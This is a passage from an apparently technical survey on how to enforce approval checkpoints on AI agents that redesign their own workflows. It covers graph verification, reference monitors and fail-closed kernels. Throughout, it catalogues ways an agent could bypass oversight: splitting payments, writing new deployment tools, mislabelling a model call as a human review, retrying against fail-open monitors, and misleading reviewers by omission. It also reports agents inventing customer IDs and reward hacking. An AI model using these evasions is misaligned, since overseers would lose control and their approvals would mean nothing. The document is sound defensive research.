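*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the theory to gates that decide on each of an agent's irreversible actions just before it happens. Such a gate can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If it lets the payment through, the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it may disrupt a run in which the confirmation would have come. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived. This limit on gates is a good reason to write checkpoints for irreversible actions as conditions on the past. A gate can enforce "no payment without an earlier confirmation", as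 long as it can recognize payments and confirmations correctly.

### Whether the reviewer was misled

A trace can show that the manager approved version h before deployment, but it is much harder to establish that nobody misled the manager about what h does.

Comparing the agent's summary with the code will reveal any false statement. Omissions are harder to detect. Suppose the summary reads "adds a discount field to the checkout page". That is true whether the field is the whole change or the release also sends card numbers to an outside server, and the manager sees the same summary in either case. A rule that summaries must mention every change to payment code would catch this omission, but it covers only the kinds of omission that somebody thought to list.

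The general condition is that any two possible runs that look the same to the reviewer must agree on every fact that should affect the decision. This condition applies to pairs of runs, so a single run can't violate it on its own. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is another example, since one slow response doesn't show whether the mean is too high.

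So a monitor that judges runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm can't catch a single violation. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a related rule about what an agent may disclose. In the paper's example, a scheduling assistant may reveal when someone is free but not why they are busy. Each proposed meeting time looks harmless, and only a comparison of two runs shows that the times offered depend on whether a busy slot is a confidential interview. Nine language models approved almost every step of such a violation when they judged actions one by one, but flagged it when they saw both runs together. The proof also applies to the misled reviewer because it uses only the fact that a single run always satisfies the condition.

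One practical solution is to enforce a stricter rule that does apply to single traces. For example, an approval of h could count only if a program that the agent can't alter produced the reviewer's display directly from h and showed the complete change. Different versions would then look different to the reviewer, so the general condition would also hold. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) studies a design of this kind, which ties each approval to an exact effect and has a trusted component display that effect. The display guarantees only that the information was visible, so a reviewer faced with a 40-kilobyte package of changes may still miss the line that matters.

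Redesign can also break conditions that compare runs. If every run of the new workflow was already possible in the old one, the new workflow keeps every single-trace property of the old one, but Clarkson and Schneider show that it can still lose a hyperproperty. Suppose the old workflow assigned each release at random to a strict or a lenient manager, and the new one sends risky releases to the lenient manager and safe ones to the strict manager. Each assignment could have happened before, so no single trace looks wrong, but the choice of reviewer now depends on how risky the release is.

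### Fixing the steps or fixing the effects

An organization can protect a checkpoint by freezing the steps around it. *Kozuchi Agent* (Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes a software-repair agent from Fujitsu that works in eight phases and can leave a phase only along a configured transition. Anyone can compare two files to confirm that such an arrangement is unchanged. But software enforces only some of the design rules. Others are instructions in the prompt, and only the record of each run shows whether the agent followed them.

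The alternative is to let the agent rearrange the workflow as long as certain conditions hold whenever a protected action takes effect. The order rule does this, so an agent may move the tests earlier, merge steps or drop useless ones. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a similar architecture, in which a supervising component checks every state change against a set of invariants. The paper covers only safety properties and leaves liveness for later work.

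Rules about effects suit a changing workflow better, but they are harder to write well. Four cases show where each approach fails.

Suppose payments above $10,000 need approval, and the agent pays a supplier $30,000 in four parts of $7,500. Each payment goes through the frozen steps and, on its own, satisfies the rule about effects. Applying the threshold to a running total fixes this. If the agent has already paid the supplier s that day without approval, a further payment of v needs approval when s + v exceeds $10,000. The second payment would then trigger the check, because it would bring the total to $15,000.

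This is still a safety property, and Ray shows that a gate can enforce such caps with one counter for each recipient and day. *Approve What, Exactly?* tested splitting a payment, which succeeded every time without a limit on the total and never with one. AP2, a protocol for payments by agents, already specifies cumulative budgets, according to *ActWithin* (2026).

However, the total has to cover the right payments. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) notes that a monitor must link each event to the entity the policy covers. If the supplier has two accounts and the counter treats them as two recipients, the agent can pay up to $20,000 a day without approval. A daily limit also doesn't prevent the agent from spreading payments over a week.

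**A new tool with the same effect.** The agent writes a tool that synchronizes folders, and one of those folders is on the live web server. Running the tool during the editing step changes the website, even though the approval and deployment steps are still frozen. A rule about effects also fails if it defines deployment as a call to the deployment tool, so it has to define deployment as any change to the live server.

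Schneider made the same point about a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its definition of sending covers every way to send a message, including obscure ones. An agent that can write tools keeps adding new ways, so the organization should define the protected action by the resource it changes and check the action at that resource. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents find other unsafe paths after a monitor blocks the direct one, so a refusal that applies to only one tool isn't enough.

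Suppose a manager approves an invoice once and the agent pays it twice. If the approval step accepts a stored approval, both runs pass through the frozen steps. The order rule also allows the second payment, unless its definition of "valid" makes approvals run out. Payments therefore need a further condition that, at every point in the trace, an invoice has been paid no more times than it has been approved.

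*Provable Compliance* (2026) proposes a protocol in which each approved transaction yields a permission that works once and only for that transaction's exact digest. If a transaction needs two approvers, both must have approved the same digest. A companion proposal, *Provable Authority* (2026), adds that approving one large payment doesn't raise the agent's standing limit.

Approvals for software releases need to be counted differently. Installing an approved version on a second server may be fine, but reinstalling an old version that the company withdrew because of a security hole is not. An approval should therefore state where it applies, how many times it can be used and when it expires.

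Suppose the agent wants to replace the test suite with a larger one that includes all the old tests. A rule that freezes the steps blocks this improvement, but a rule about effects allows it if the condition is that the version has passed every original test.

In general, a new check can safely replace an old one if it rejects everything the old one would have rejected. Few replacements meet this standard. Suppose that out of 100 bad versions, the old tests miss 10 and a new AI reviewer misses only 4, but the old tests would have caught 3 of those 4. The new reviewer is better on average, but replacing the tests with it would let those 3 through. Keeping both checks would let only 1 through. Unless cost or delay rules it out, the agent should add the new check and leave the old one in place.

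Part of the purpose of the manager's approval is that a responsible person makes the decision. An AI reviewer doesn't serve that purpose even if it is more accurate, so error rates can't settle whether it should replace the manager. If the organization wants to keep that purpose, the rule has to require human approval explicitly, even when the rest of the workflow can change.

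## Can a redesigned workflow be verified before it runs?

A redesigned workflow can be partly verified before it runs. If the workflow exists as an explicit graph, a program can find, in a fraction of a second, any route to deployment that avoids the approval step. But the result is only as accurate as the graph, and agents often write their workflows as ordinary code, for which no program can determine in every case whether such a route exists. Business process researchers have studied both the method and its limits since the 1990s.

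### Soundness

These researchers often model a workflow as a Petri net, which consists of places that hold tokens and transitions that represent steps. A step can happen when each of its input places holds a token. It takes one token from each input place and puts one in each output place. A workflow net is a Petri net with one place where a case starts and one where it ends. A release would start as a token in the start place, and the positions of the tokens would show its progress.

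A workflow net is sound, in the definition that van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues give in *Soundness of Workflow Nets*, if it meets three requirements:

1. Whatever has happened so far, the case can still reach the end.
2. When the case reaches the end, no tokens remain anywhere else.
3. Every step can happen in at least one run.

A program can test all three at once by connecting the end of the net back to its start and checking whether the connected net is live and bounded. The original net is sound exactly when both properties hold. "Live" means that, from any state the net can reach, every step can still happen later. "Bounded" means that the number of tokens cannot grow without limit.

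Human designers often make mistakes in workflows. Van der Aalst and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,000 process models in which at least 10% had errors. Of 604 models published by the software company SAP, 20.9% had errors. In some of those, the designers had confused a job opening with the applications for it, so the process got stuck when several people applied for one job.

A soundness check catches only careless removals of a checkpoint. If the agent deletes the approval step but deployment still waits for a token from it, the release gets stuck, which breaks the first requirement. If the agent redirects the tests to deployment and leaves the approval step in the net with nothing leading to it, that step can never run, which breaks the third. But the workflow stays sound if the agent deletes the step and connects the tests to deployment, or keeps the step and adds a path around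 it. The check doesn't depend on what the steps mean, so it treats a manager's approval like any other step.

### Changing a process while it is running

Reichert and Dadam have studied changes to running workflows since *ADEPTflex* (1998). Their *Realizing Adaptive Process-aware Information Systems with ADEPT2* (2008) describes a later system in which users insert, move or delete whole steps, among other operations, instead of adding or removing single nodes and arrows, which would force the system to recheck the whole process. Each operation has conditions that must hold before and after it, and turns one sound workflow into another. Reichert and Dadam expected this guarantee to matter even more if "intelligent software agents" made the changes.

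Deleting a step can also leave later steps without data. Suppose deployment reads an approval record that the approval step writes. If someone deletes the approval step, ADEPT2 offers several repairs. It can also delete deployment, insert another step that writes the record, or call a service, such as an electronic form, that supplies it. Deleting deployment is safe. The other two repairs guarantee that a record exists but not that a manager made the decision, so an agent could carry out either one with a line of code that writes "approved".

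Changes also affect cases already in progress. Suppose the company adds a security review between the tests and the approval. ADEPT2 applies the change to a release only if the release's history could also have occurred in the new workflow. A release still in testing can switch, but one that has already been approved can't, because the new workflow requires the security review before approval.

This rule works well for added checks but gives no protection when someone removes one. A release waiting for approval has already been edited and tested, and that history also fits a workflow with no approval step. The release could switch to that workflow and go live unapproved. An organization that lets agents change running workflows needs another rule, such as requiring every case to keep the checkpoints it started with.

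Reichert and Dadam cover only structural correctness and warn that a structurally correct change can still break a business rule. Ly, Rinderle and Dadam (2008), in *Integration and verification of semantic constraints in adaptive process management systems*, added such rules, such as one against combining incompatible drugs in a treatment. After a change, their method rechecks only the rules that the change could affect.

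Much of this also applies to agents. Coverage and order are business rules in this sense, so a redesign can be structurally correct and still break them. Edits with known effects are easier to check than arbitrary ones, and cases in progress need a separate check. However, these methods require an explicit model of the process, and an agent's workflow may exist only as code and prompts.

### How Agentproof finds a way around the approval

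Agentproof, a verification tool by Xavier and colleagues, automatically builds a model of a workflow. It converts workflows written with LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google ADK, four frameworks for building agents, into a common graph format. Each node has a type, such as tool, language model, router or human, and each tool node lists the tools it can call.

The original release workflow becomes the graph start → edit → test → approve → deploy → end. Suppose the agent adds an arrow from test to deploy for urgent fixes. The coverage check then takes four steps:

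1. The organization lists the protected tools, here the deployment tool.
2. The program removes every human node and the arrows attached to it. In this graph, only "approve" disappears.
3. Beginning at the start, the program visits every node it can reach by following arrows. For each node, it records which node it came from.
4. If it reaches a node that calls a protected tool, it traces these records back to the start and reports the path.

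In the original workflow, the search reaches "edit" and "test" but can go no further. With the shortcut, it also reaches "deploy" and returns the path start → edit → test → deploy, so a reviewer can see which arrow to check.

A second check covers the order of events. It combines the graph with a finite automaton, a machine that is in one of a few states and can change state at each event. For the release workflow, the states "unapproved", "approved" and "violation" are enough. An approval moves the automaton from "unapproved" to "approved", and any later edit moves it back. A deployment in the "unapproved" state moves it to "violation". The program searches over pairs of a node and a state and reports any path that ends in a violation. A graph with n nodes and an automaton with q states have at most n × q pairs, so the search always finishes, even if the workflow contains loops.

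Because Agentproof's policy language can't express this rule, someone would have to build the automaton by hand. The two searches would give these results for four edits to the release workflow:

| The agent's edit | Coverage check | Search with the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a shortcut from tests to deployment | finds the problem | finds the problem |
| Adds a bug fix between approval and deployment | misses it | finds the problem |
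| Deploys whatever the manager answers | misses it | misses it |
| Writes release notes while the manager decides, then deploys when both have finished | false alarm | false alarm |

In the second case, every path still includes an approval, but the bug fix returns the automaton to "unapproved". Both searches miss the third problem because Agentproof's graph search uses the same event for a human step whether the person agrees or refuses.

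The fourth edit saves time without weakening the approval. The searches flag it because they follow the arrow from the release notes to deployment and don't check that deployment also waits for the manager. A workflow net would represent this correctly, since deployment would need a token from both steps. Xavier and colleagues accept such false alarms so that they never miss a path in the graph. They haven't measured how often the false alarms occur.

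### Results on 18 workflows

To test the tool, Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 workflows with 5 to 12 nodes each. Agentproof found that five had structural defects, such as a step with no way out, and that ten had no human step. The team deliberately included typical mistakes, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how common such problems are in real systems. The figures from business processes come from models that companies used, but they cover structural errors made by human designers.

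The ten workflows without a human step are also weak evidence of missing oversight. Agentproof counted them with its weaker test, which looks for a human step anywhere in the graph, and many may not need one. Xavier and colleagues report one false alarm and 75% precision for this test, leaving out findings they considered arguable. That implies that three of the ten were clear problems and six were arguable.

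The team's graph search found a missing review after an agent drafts an email, which ten randomly generated runs of each workflow had not revealed. This is a single case, but I would expect graph search to have the same advantage over ordinary testing elsewhere, because a few test runs will usually miss a shortcut that the workflow rarely uses, whereas a graph search finds it however rare it is.

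The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes and 4 milliseconds on one with 1,000. A search such as AFlow's could therefore check every candidate workflow before running it on any task, and the 20 checks would add almost no time to the search.

### Where the graph misleads

In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof recognizes a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would classify a real review called "manager_sign_off" as a call to a language model and raise a false alarm. More dangerously, a workflow would pass if an agent replaced the manager with a model call named "human_review".

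Xavier and colleagues suggest better signals, such as the markers that make LangGraph pause or an explicit label from the developer. But these signals are also part of the workflow's code, so an agent that writes the code can write them. It would be safer for the organization to keep its own list of review steps outside the workflow and link each one to a service that actually contacts a reviewer.

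The list of protected tools has a similar weakness, because the search ignores any unlisted tool, such as the folder synchronizer that changes the live website. The organization can instead protect every tool that nobody has judged harmless, which works for narrow tools. But coding agents usually have a tool that can run any command, including one that deploys. Protecting this tool means the agent needs approval for routine work, while leaving it unprotected means the coverage check proves little about deployment. The graph can't solve this problem, so the live server also has to check what reaches it.

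A third problem is that some frameworks let an agent add steps or change routes during a run, and the result of a check made before the run does not apply to the new graph.

When workflows are written in general-purpose code, like the Python agents that ADAS generates, no program can correctly decide for every workflow whether it can deploy without approval. If such a checker existed, we could take any program P that doesn't deploy anything and write a workflow that runs P and then deploys without approval. This workflow can reach deployment if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any such program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that.

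The same limit can apply to diagrams. Some workflow languages have a cancel operation that clears all tokens from part of the net, for instance when a customer withdraws an order. Van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues prove in *Soundness of Workflow Nets with Reset Arcs is Undecidable!* that no program can decide soundness for every net with this feature. *Soundness of Workflow Nets* extends the result to most other proposed definitions of soundness.

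These proofs rule out a checker that always gives a correct yes or no, but not one that sometimes returns "can't tell", which the organization can treat as a refusal. For example, a search for routes to deployment can ignore cancellation. It may then follow some paths that could never happen, but it won't miss a real one. However, the checker will also refuse some good redesigns because it can't analyse them.

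### Making redesigns easier to check

An organization can get fewer "can't tell" answers by having the agent write its workflow in a restricted language. In ADEPT2, every branch and loop has one entry and one exit, and these blocks can be nested but can't overlap. Reichert and Dadam added a few extensions, such as links between parallel branches, to cover more processes. In *Verification of Workflow Nets*, van der Aalst similarly gives a set of transformation rules for building and modifying correct procedures.

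Such a language need not limit flexibility much, since ADEPT2 can express the same sequences, branches and loops as AFlow. But the organization must also restrict what happens inside each step, because a step that can run any Python code can contain a second workflow that the checker does not examine. Agentproof tests whether each tool step declares a tool, but not whether the declaration is complete.

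A workflow that changes over time has to be verified after every edit, which adds little delay at these speeds. The agent must not be able to tamper with the checker, so Xavier and colleagues propose running it in a build pipeline that the workflow's author can't modify. They haven't tested whether a determined attacker could design a harmful workflow that passes. A build pipeline also checks only new versions before they go live, so it misses changes made during a run. To cover those, the software that executes the workflow must pause, check the new graph and confirm that the current case keeps its checkpoints.

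### Letting the agent propose changes but not make them

Changes during a run are easier to control if the agent can't make them directly. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (Fournier and Limonad, 2026) describes one such system, CUGA FLO. A conventional workflow engine holds the process and controls when each step runs. At certain points, it pauses so that an agent can propose one of seven actions: continue, skip the next step, jump to another step, swap two steps, stop the process, remove a step or add one. A list outside the model specifies which actions the process permits. If the agent proposes a prohibited action, the system replaces it with a default, such as continuing on the normal route.

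The paper's example is a loan process that normally approves applicants with a credit score above 0.6. One applicant scores 0.82 but is under a regulatory restriction. The agent proposes a jump to the rejection step, and the engine carries it out.

This process prohibits skipping the next step but permits jumps, which can pass over any number of steps. With the same permissions in the release workflow, an agent could jump from the tests straight to deployment. The list restricts the type of action, but whether a jump bypasses a checkpoint depends on where it lands. The engine could catch such jumps by treating each proposed jump as a new arrow in the graph and running the coverage check before following it.

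Continuing by default is safe if the agent wanted to skip an approval, but not if it wanted to stop a faulty release. In the loan example, neither the permitted nor the prohibited list includes adding or removing steps. An organization should treat such unlisted actions as prohibited. Fournier and Limonad illustrate the system with two loan applications and report no measurements, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works in practice.

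### Giving the agent only part of the procedure

*StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives the agent more freedom. A file called a runbook lists the phases of a task, the permitted moves between them and the checks that come before each move. To enter a new phase, the agent has to ask the StateM software. If the runbook doesn't list the move or a check fails, the agent stays in its current phase.

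During a run, the agent can add checks if the runbook allows it. Qin and colleagues say that weakening or deleting a user's checks should require a separate decision by someone authorized to make it. This restriction makes the agent's own changes easy to verify, because adding a condition to an existing move can't open a new route to deployment. At worst, the agent adds a condition that nothing can meet, and the release never finishes.

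The division depends on protection outside StateM. The runbook is an ordinary text file, and Qin and colleagues warn that its format doesn't stop an agent from editing the user's part. StateM also can't detect a missing requirement if nobody wrote it down. Its checks don't all give the same assurance, because some are commands the software runs or decisions a person makes, while others are checklists the agent ticks off itself.

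Strict checks between phases seem compatible with good performance. On the 89-task benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.5 scored 92.1% with StateM and 83.1% in a published run without it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks, because the runbook also contained procedures the team had developed on the same benchmark. In a later run with GPT-5.6, reviewers flagged nine of 445 attempts for possible reward hacking, and the team agreed that four successes should not count. The team kept the main runbook fixed in that run, so the results don't show whether an agent would leave the user's checks alone if it could edit them.

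### Signing workflows

Someone can also alter a workflow after it has passed verification. *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks* (Li, Chen and Li, 2026) studies this problem in libraries from which many agents download workflows. Agents that contribute to the library sign records of their runs with a secret key, which makes later changes to the records detectable. An agent that downloads a workflow also receives some of these records. It checks the signatures and uses a language model to help judge whether each step matches what happened in the recorded runs.

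In experiments, tampering with workflows lowered accuracy on reasoning and programming tasks by up to 73 percentage points. A defence against this tampering missed about 20% of the tampered workflows and rejected between 8% and 23% of the untampered ones, depending on the dataset. These error rates would be too high for a check that protects deployments or payments.

The defence also addresses a different threat from the one posed by an agent that redesigns its own workflow. Such an agent could remove the approval step, run the new workflow and sign accurate records of those runs. The records would match the new workflow, but they would not show that it should have included an approval step.

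To protect an approval step, the organization should sign the digest of the exact workflow version that passed verification, and the engine should refuse to run any other version. This detects any change to the file without relying on a language model's judgement, as long as the agent can't use the signing key or alter the engine. But the signature doesn't control what a model does within an allowed step.

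## What can stop a skipped check while the agent is working?

Even if a verified workflow has no route around the approval step, a model working inside a permitted step can still run a deployment command without approval. To prevent this, a component must check each protected action when the agent attempts it. The component works only if the agent can't avoid it, alter it or get past it by trying repeatedly.

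### The reference monitor

The standard design dates from 1972, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them could write programs, and one might be hostile. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use data, a program or a device against a list of what the user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

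1. **It is tamper-proof.** If a program can change the monitor, the monitor's decisions are worthless.
2. **It always runs.** Any program that can act without the monitor becomes part of the security system and has to meet the same requirements.
3. **It is small enough to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended the check whenever the operating system did work for that program, which violated the second requirement. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor didn't help because, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was too large to meet the third. An agent's tools raise the same problem. If a monitor checks which tool the agent calls but not what the tool then does, the organization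 has to trust every tool as much as it trusts the monitor.

Security engineers call the second requirement complete mediation. It applies during startup, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it makes reusing stored decisions risky. If a manager withdraws an approval, for example, the withdrawal must reach the monitor before the next deployment.

A rule in the agent's prompt, such as "never deploy without approval", meets none of the three requirements, as Li, Huang and colleagues argue in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026). The model can break the rule, an agent that edits its own prompts can delete it, and nobody can test a large model on every possible input. Clear wording still helps, as it did in ImpossibleBench.

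A check that runs only when the agent calls it can be skipped, even if it is tamper-proof and small. For example, if a workflow calls an approval service before deploying, a redesign can leave out that call. According to *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), even the most capable governance tools for agents run in the same process as the agent, often as optional hooks. They may inspect a tool call but not the later actions of a program that the tool starts. Li, Huang and colleagues found that three widely used coding agents tied access checks to individual tools, so a refusal by one tool did not apply to the others.

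### One deployment, step by step

Suppose the manager approves version A of the website. The agent then fixes one more bug, which produces version B, and tries to deploy B. A monitor in front of the live server would handle the attempt in five steps:

1. **Intercept the action.** The server accepts new versions only from the monitor, so the request has to go there whether it comes from the deployment tool, a shell command or a script.
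2. **Identify the version.** The monitor copies the files and computes their digest itself. If it relied on a digest from the agent, the agent could send A's digest with B's files. Without its own copy, the agent could swap the files after the check.
3. **Update the rule's state.** The monitor keeps a list of valid approvals, which it receives from the approval service and not from the agent. It then tests whether adding "deploy B" to the events so far would break the order rule. It would, because the list contains only A.
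4. **Choose a response.** The monitor can allow the deployment, refuse it, ask the manager about B, or hold B while the agent continues with other work. Here it can do anything except allow it.
5. **Act and record.** If the manager approves B, the monitor marks that approval as used before it sends the files, so that two simultaneous requests can't both use it. It records the decision in a log that the agent can't edit.

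*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses the same test as in step 3. Its software adds each proposed tool call to the trace and blocks the call if the resulting trace would definitely break a rule. It waits until the run has ended to check rules that require something to happen eventually.

A refusal also has to hold when the agent tries again. AgentLTL's "block-and-warn" mode blocks a call and gives the reason, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it unchanged. That may be reasonable for a reminder, but it would let the agent deploy B on the second attempt.

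### When the monitor is down

When a monitor crashes or responds too slowly, a fail-closed system blocks the action, while a fail-open system lets it through. If a fail-open monitor times out on one request in 1,000, independently each time, an agent that keeps retrying a refused deployment has a 63% chance of getting it through within 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the monitor, because software often retries failed commands automatically.

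*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) distinguishes two levels of fail-closed behavior. At the level of a single request, the system denies the action if the monitor is unreachable, reports an error, or returns an answer that is unreadable or has an invalid signature. At the level of the whole system, the agent refuses to start without a working monitor and stops taking consequential actions if the monitor becomes unreachable. The second level covers installations where someone forgot to connect the monitor.

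A system can also fail open when the agent and the monitor disagree. In *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a verifier could reject an agent's proposal up to three times in a turn. After the third rejection, the system accepted the last proposal so that the episode could continue. The researchers counted any resulting violations, so this rule did not hide failures. In a real release process, the same rule would let an agent deploy anything by resubmitting it after each rejection.

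Failing closed stops releases whenever the monitor is down. A monitor that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year, and the company may need to release a security fix during those hours. The company therefore needs an emergency release route that only a person can use.

Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do damage, by leaving a system in an inconsistent state. For example, a release might be stopped after it has changed the customer database but before it has updated the software that reads it. The monitor should therefore decide whether to allow the whole release before its first irreversible step.

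### Three places to put the check

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) and AgentLTL check an action as it passes from the model to its tools. Agent-C, described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), intervenes while the model is still writing the action. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) checks an action's effects just before they leave the agent's environment.

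| System | What it guarantees | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Checks the rules before each action that the agent's framework handles | Programs started by a tool |
| Agent-C | No tool call breaks a written rule | Programs started by a tool |
| AgentLTL | Blocks a call that would definitely break a rule | Programs started by a tool, and repeated calls in block-and-warn mode |
| Kairos | No effect leaves the environment until the monitor releases it | The monitor may release the wrong effects |

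An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In the release workflow, an attempt to deploy would trigger the rule, which would stop the deployment if the version had no valid approval. Other possible responses are asking the user, running a predefined action or having the model examine its own plan, though the last is a self-check rather than a checkpoint. In tests by Wang and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code runs and added only milliseconds of delay.

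Language models write one short piece of text at a time, so Agent-C can check a tool call while the model is still writing it. It uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, to check whether the call would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C backs up and has the model write something else. For commercial models that don't provide the probabilities this requires, Agent-C rejects whole calls and requests new ones.

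In one test case, a customer wanted to return a camera. An agent with a different guardrail opened the order without first confirming who the customer was. Agent-C's rule let the model open the order only after a successful identity lookup, and only if the order belonged to that customer.

Across simulated retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised conformance with the rules from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Conformance reached 100% because Agent-C never executes a call that breaks a formal rule, and this doesn't show that the rules were right. The later conference version of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports a more informative result, that the share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5.

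How a monitor refuses also matters. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 artificial procedures and scored each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. Block-and-warn raised the average score for five of the seven. A stricter mode, which ended the run after three violations of the same rule, lowered the score for three of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, scored 0.60 without enforcement, 0.87 with block-and-warn and 0.53 with the stricter mode. An agent whose run has ended can't go back and do the steps it missed. The best approach is probably to firmly refuse a protected action but let the agent continue with the rest of the task.

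AgentSpec, Agent-C and AgentLTL all depend on recognizing an action from the tool call. If the agent writes a script that deploys the website, they can examine the command that starts the script and perhaps the script's text, but no program can predict what every script will do.

Kairos avoids this problem by running the agent in a small virtual machine. The agent can change files outside the machine or reach other computers only through the monitor, so deploying by script produces the same kind of network request as deploying by tool.

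Kairos can also hold an action's effect until the monitor decides whether to allow it. It applies file changes to a copy that only the agent sees. If the agent needs only confirmation that a request succeeded, Kairos can hold the request and return a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real answer, the monitor has to decide before the request goes out.

Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows an online guide and installs a hook, a script that runs whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many hooks are harmless, so the monitor holds the change for a later decision. When the agent saves its work, the hook runs and tries to send a private key to an outside server. The monitor refuses the request and, based on this evidence, discards the hook too. A monitor that had to decide immediately would have had to block a possibly useful hook or let a harmful one through.

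Kairos guarantees that nothing leaves the virtual machine unless the monitor releases it, even if the agent is hostile. This guarantee requires that the virtual machine has no other exits, that the monitor and its host computer work correctly, and that the company supplying the model doesn't cooperate with an attacker. Kairos doesn't guarantee that the monitor releases the right effects. The operator's written policy settles most cases, and by default a language model decides the rest. An organization that wants a manager to approve each release would have to put that requirement in the policy or have a person decide the cases the policy doesn't settle.

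On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent, attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time with Kairos and 47.0% without it. Agents completed 85.1% of harmless tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. These attacks come from outside the agent, so the results are only indirect evidence that Kairos would stop an agent from dropping a check to save time.

### The Unfireable Safety Kernel

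The Unfireable Safety Kernel, from the company ARYA Labs, is closest to the problem of an agent that edits its own safeguards. Dobrin and Chmiel set four requirements for a control over such an agent:

1. **Separate process.** The control runs in its own process, and the agent can't change its code, settings or stored data.
2. **Only path.** Every consequential action goes through the control before it takes effect, and the agent has no other route.
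3. **Fail-closed.** If the control is missing or broken, individual actions and the agent as a whole stop.
4. **Outside evidence.** Every allowed action leaves an entry in a log that outsiders can verify. The log also carries signatures made with a key that the control doesn't hold.

The first two requirements closely match Anderson's first two. The fourth helps if the control has been compromised, because a compromised control can't forge a log that passes verification. In three commercial or open systems that Dobrin and Chmiel compared with their own, the agent calls the control, so none meets the second requirement. The kernel can't meet it alone either, because the organization also has to close every other route to the live server with restricted permissions and sandboxes.

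ARYA Labs tested the kernel on a self-improving system that modifies its own components. An adversarial program tried to change the system 1,000 times, and the kernel blocked all 704 attempts aimed at the system's safety-critical core. It also blocked 300 further changes after an operator activated the kill switch. In a separate test, none of 6,240 authorization requests resulted in a bypass.

The same company wrote the kernel, the governed system and the adversary. The 704 attempts came from one program whose designers could try only the attacks they had thought of, so they weren't an independent random sample of all possible attacks. If they had been, the result would put the success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. Anderson made the same point about the teams that tried to break into military computers: when such a team fails, the security of the system is still unknown. A kernel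 that refused everything would also have refused all 704 attempts, so the result doesn't show whether this kernel lets legitimate changes through.

Dobrin and Chmiel used an automated checker to prove, within set bounds, that the kernel's decision function fails closed. The proof covers cases that no tester thought of, but it doesn't cover the rest of the installation. The kernel can't stop an operator who signs a harmful policy, and an attacker who overloads it can halt the agent's work.

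### What enforcement costs

A simple monitor adds little delay. Kairos adds about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request, so a task with 10,000 file operations would take about 19 seconds longer. Few other teams have measured this delay. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the August 2026 survey, compares six enforcement systems and finds that five give no figure for it. None of the survey's 38 studies measures how much longer a whole task takes. Using a language model as the verifier adds more overhead, and in the experiment by Sah and colleagues it multiplied the amount of text the models processed by 2.0 to 2.8. In the release workflow, the half-hour wait for the manager would outweigh all of these delays.

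Refusing legitimate work is a more serious problem. When Hempel and colleagues had Kairos refuse everything it couldn't approve under its policy, agents completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks, about half as many as when Kairos could hold effects. The extra refusals left the attack success rate about the same.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study in which formal monitors caught most attacks in recorded traces but also raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs. Such tests may overstate how often false alarms occur, because the traces in existing benchmarks mostly lack approvals and timestamps, as *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) finds. Without a record of approvals, a monitor enforcing the rule "no deployment without an earlier approval" flags every deployment, including legitimate ones. A company that connects its monitor to its approval service would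 avoid these false alarms.

Sah and colleagues reported the most pessimistic results, from a study of simulated airline and retail customer service. Their verifier intervened in up to 94% of episodes, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without violating a policy. After an intervention, agents completed the task at most 21% of the time. In many of the violations, agents invented customer identifiers to get past an identity check.

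This is weak evidence against reference monitors. The agents used two small models, each acting as its own verifier, and the system accepted a rejected action after three attempts. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* rates the finding's certainty at its lowest level. With Agent-C's exact rules, agents completed slightly more tasks from the same family. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also finds that exact checks before an action can raise task success, because they prevent mistakes the agent could not have undone. Enforcement seems to reduce task success less when the check is accurate and the agent can find a permitted way to continue.

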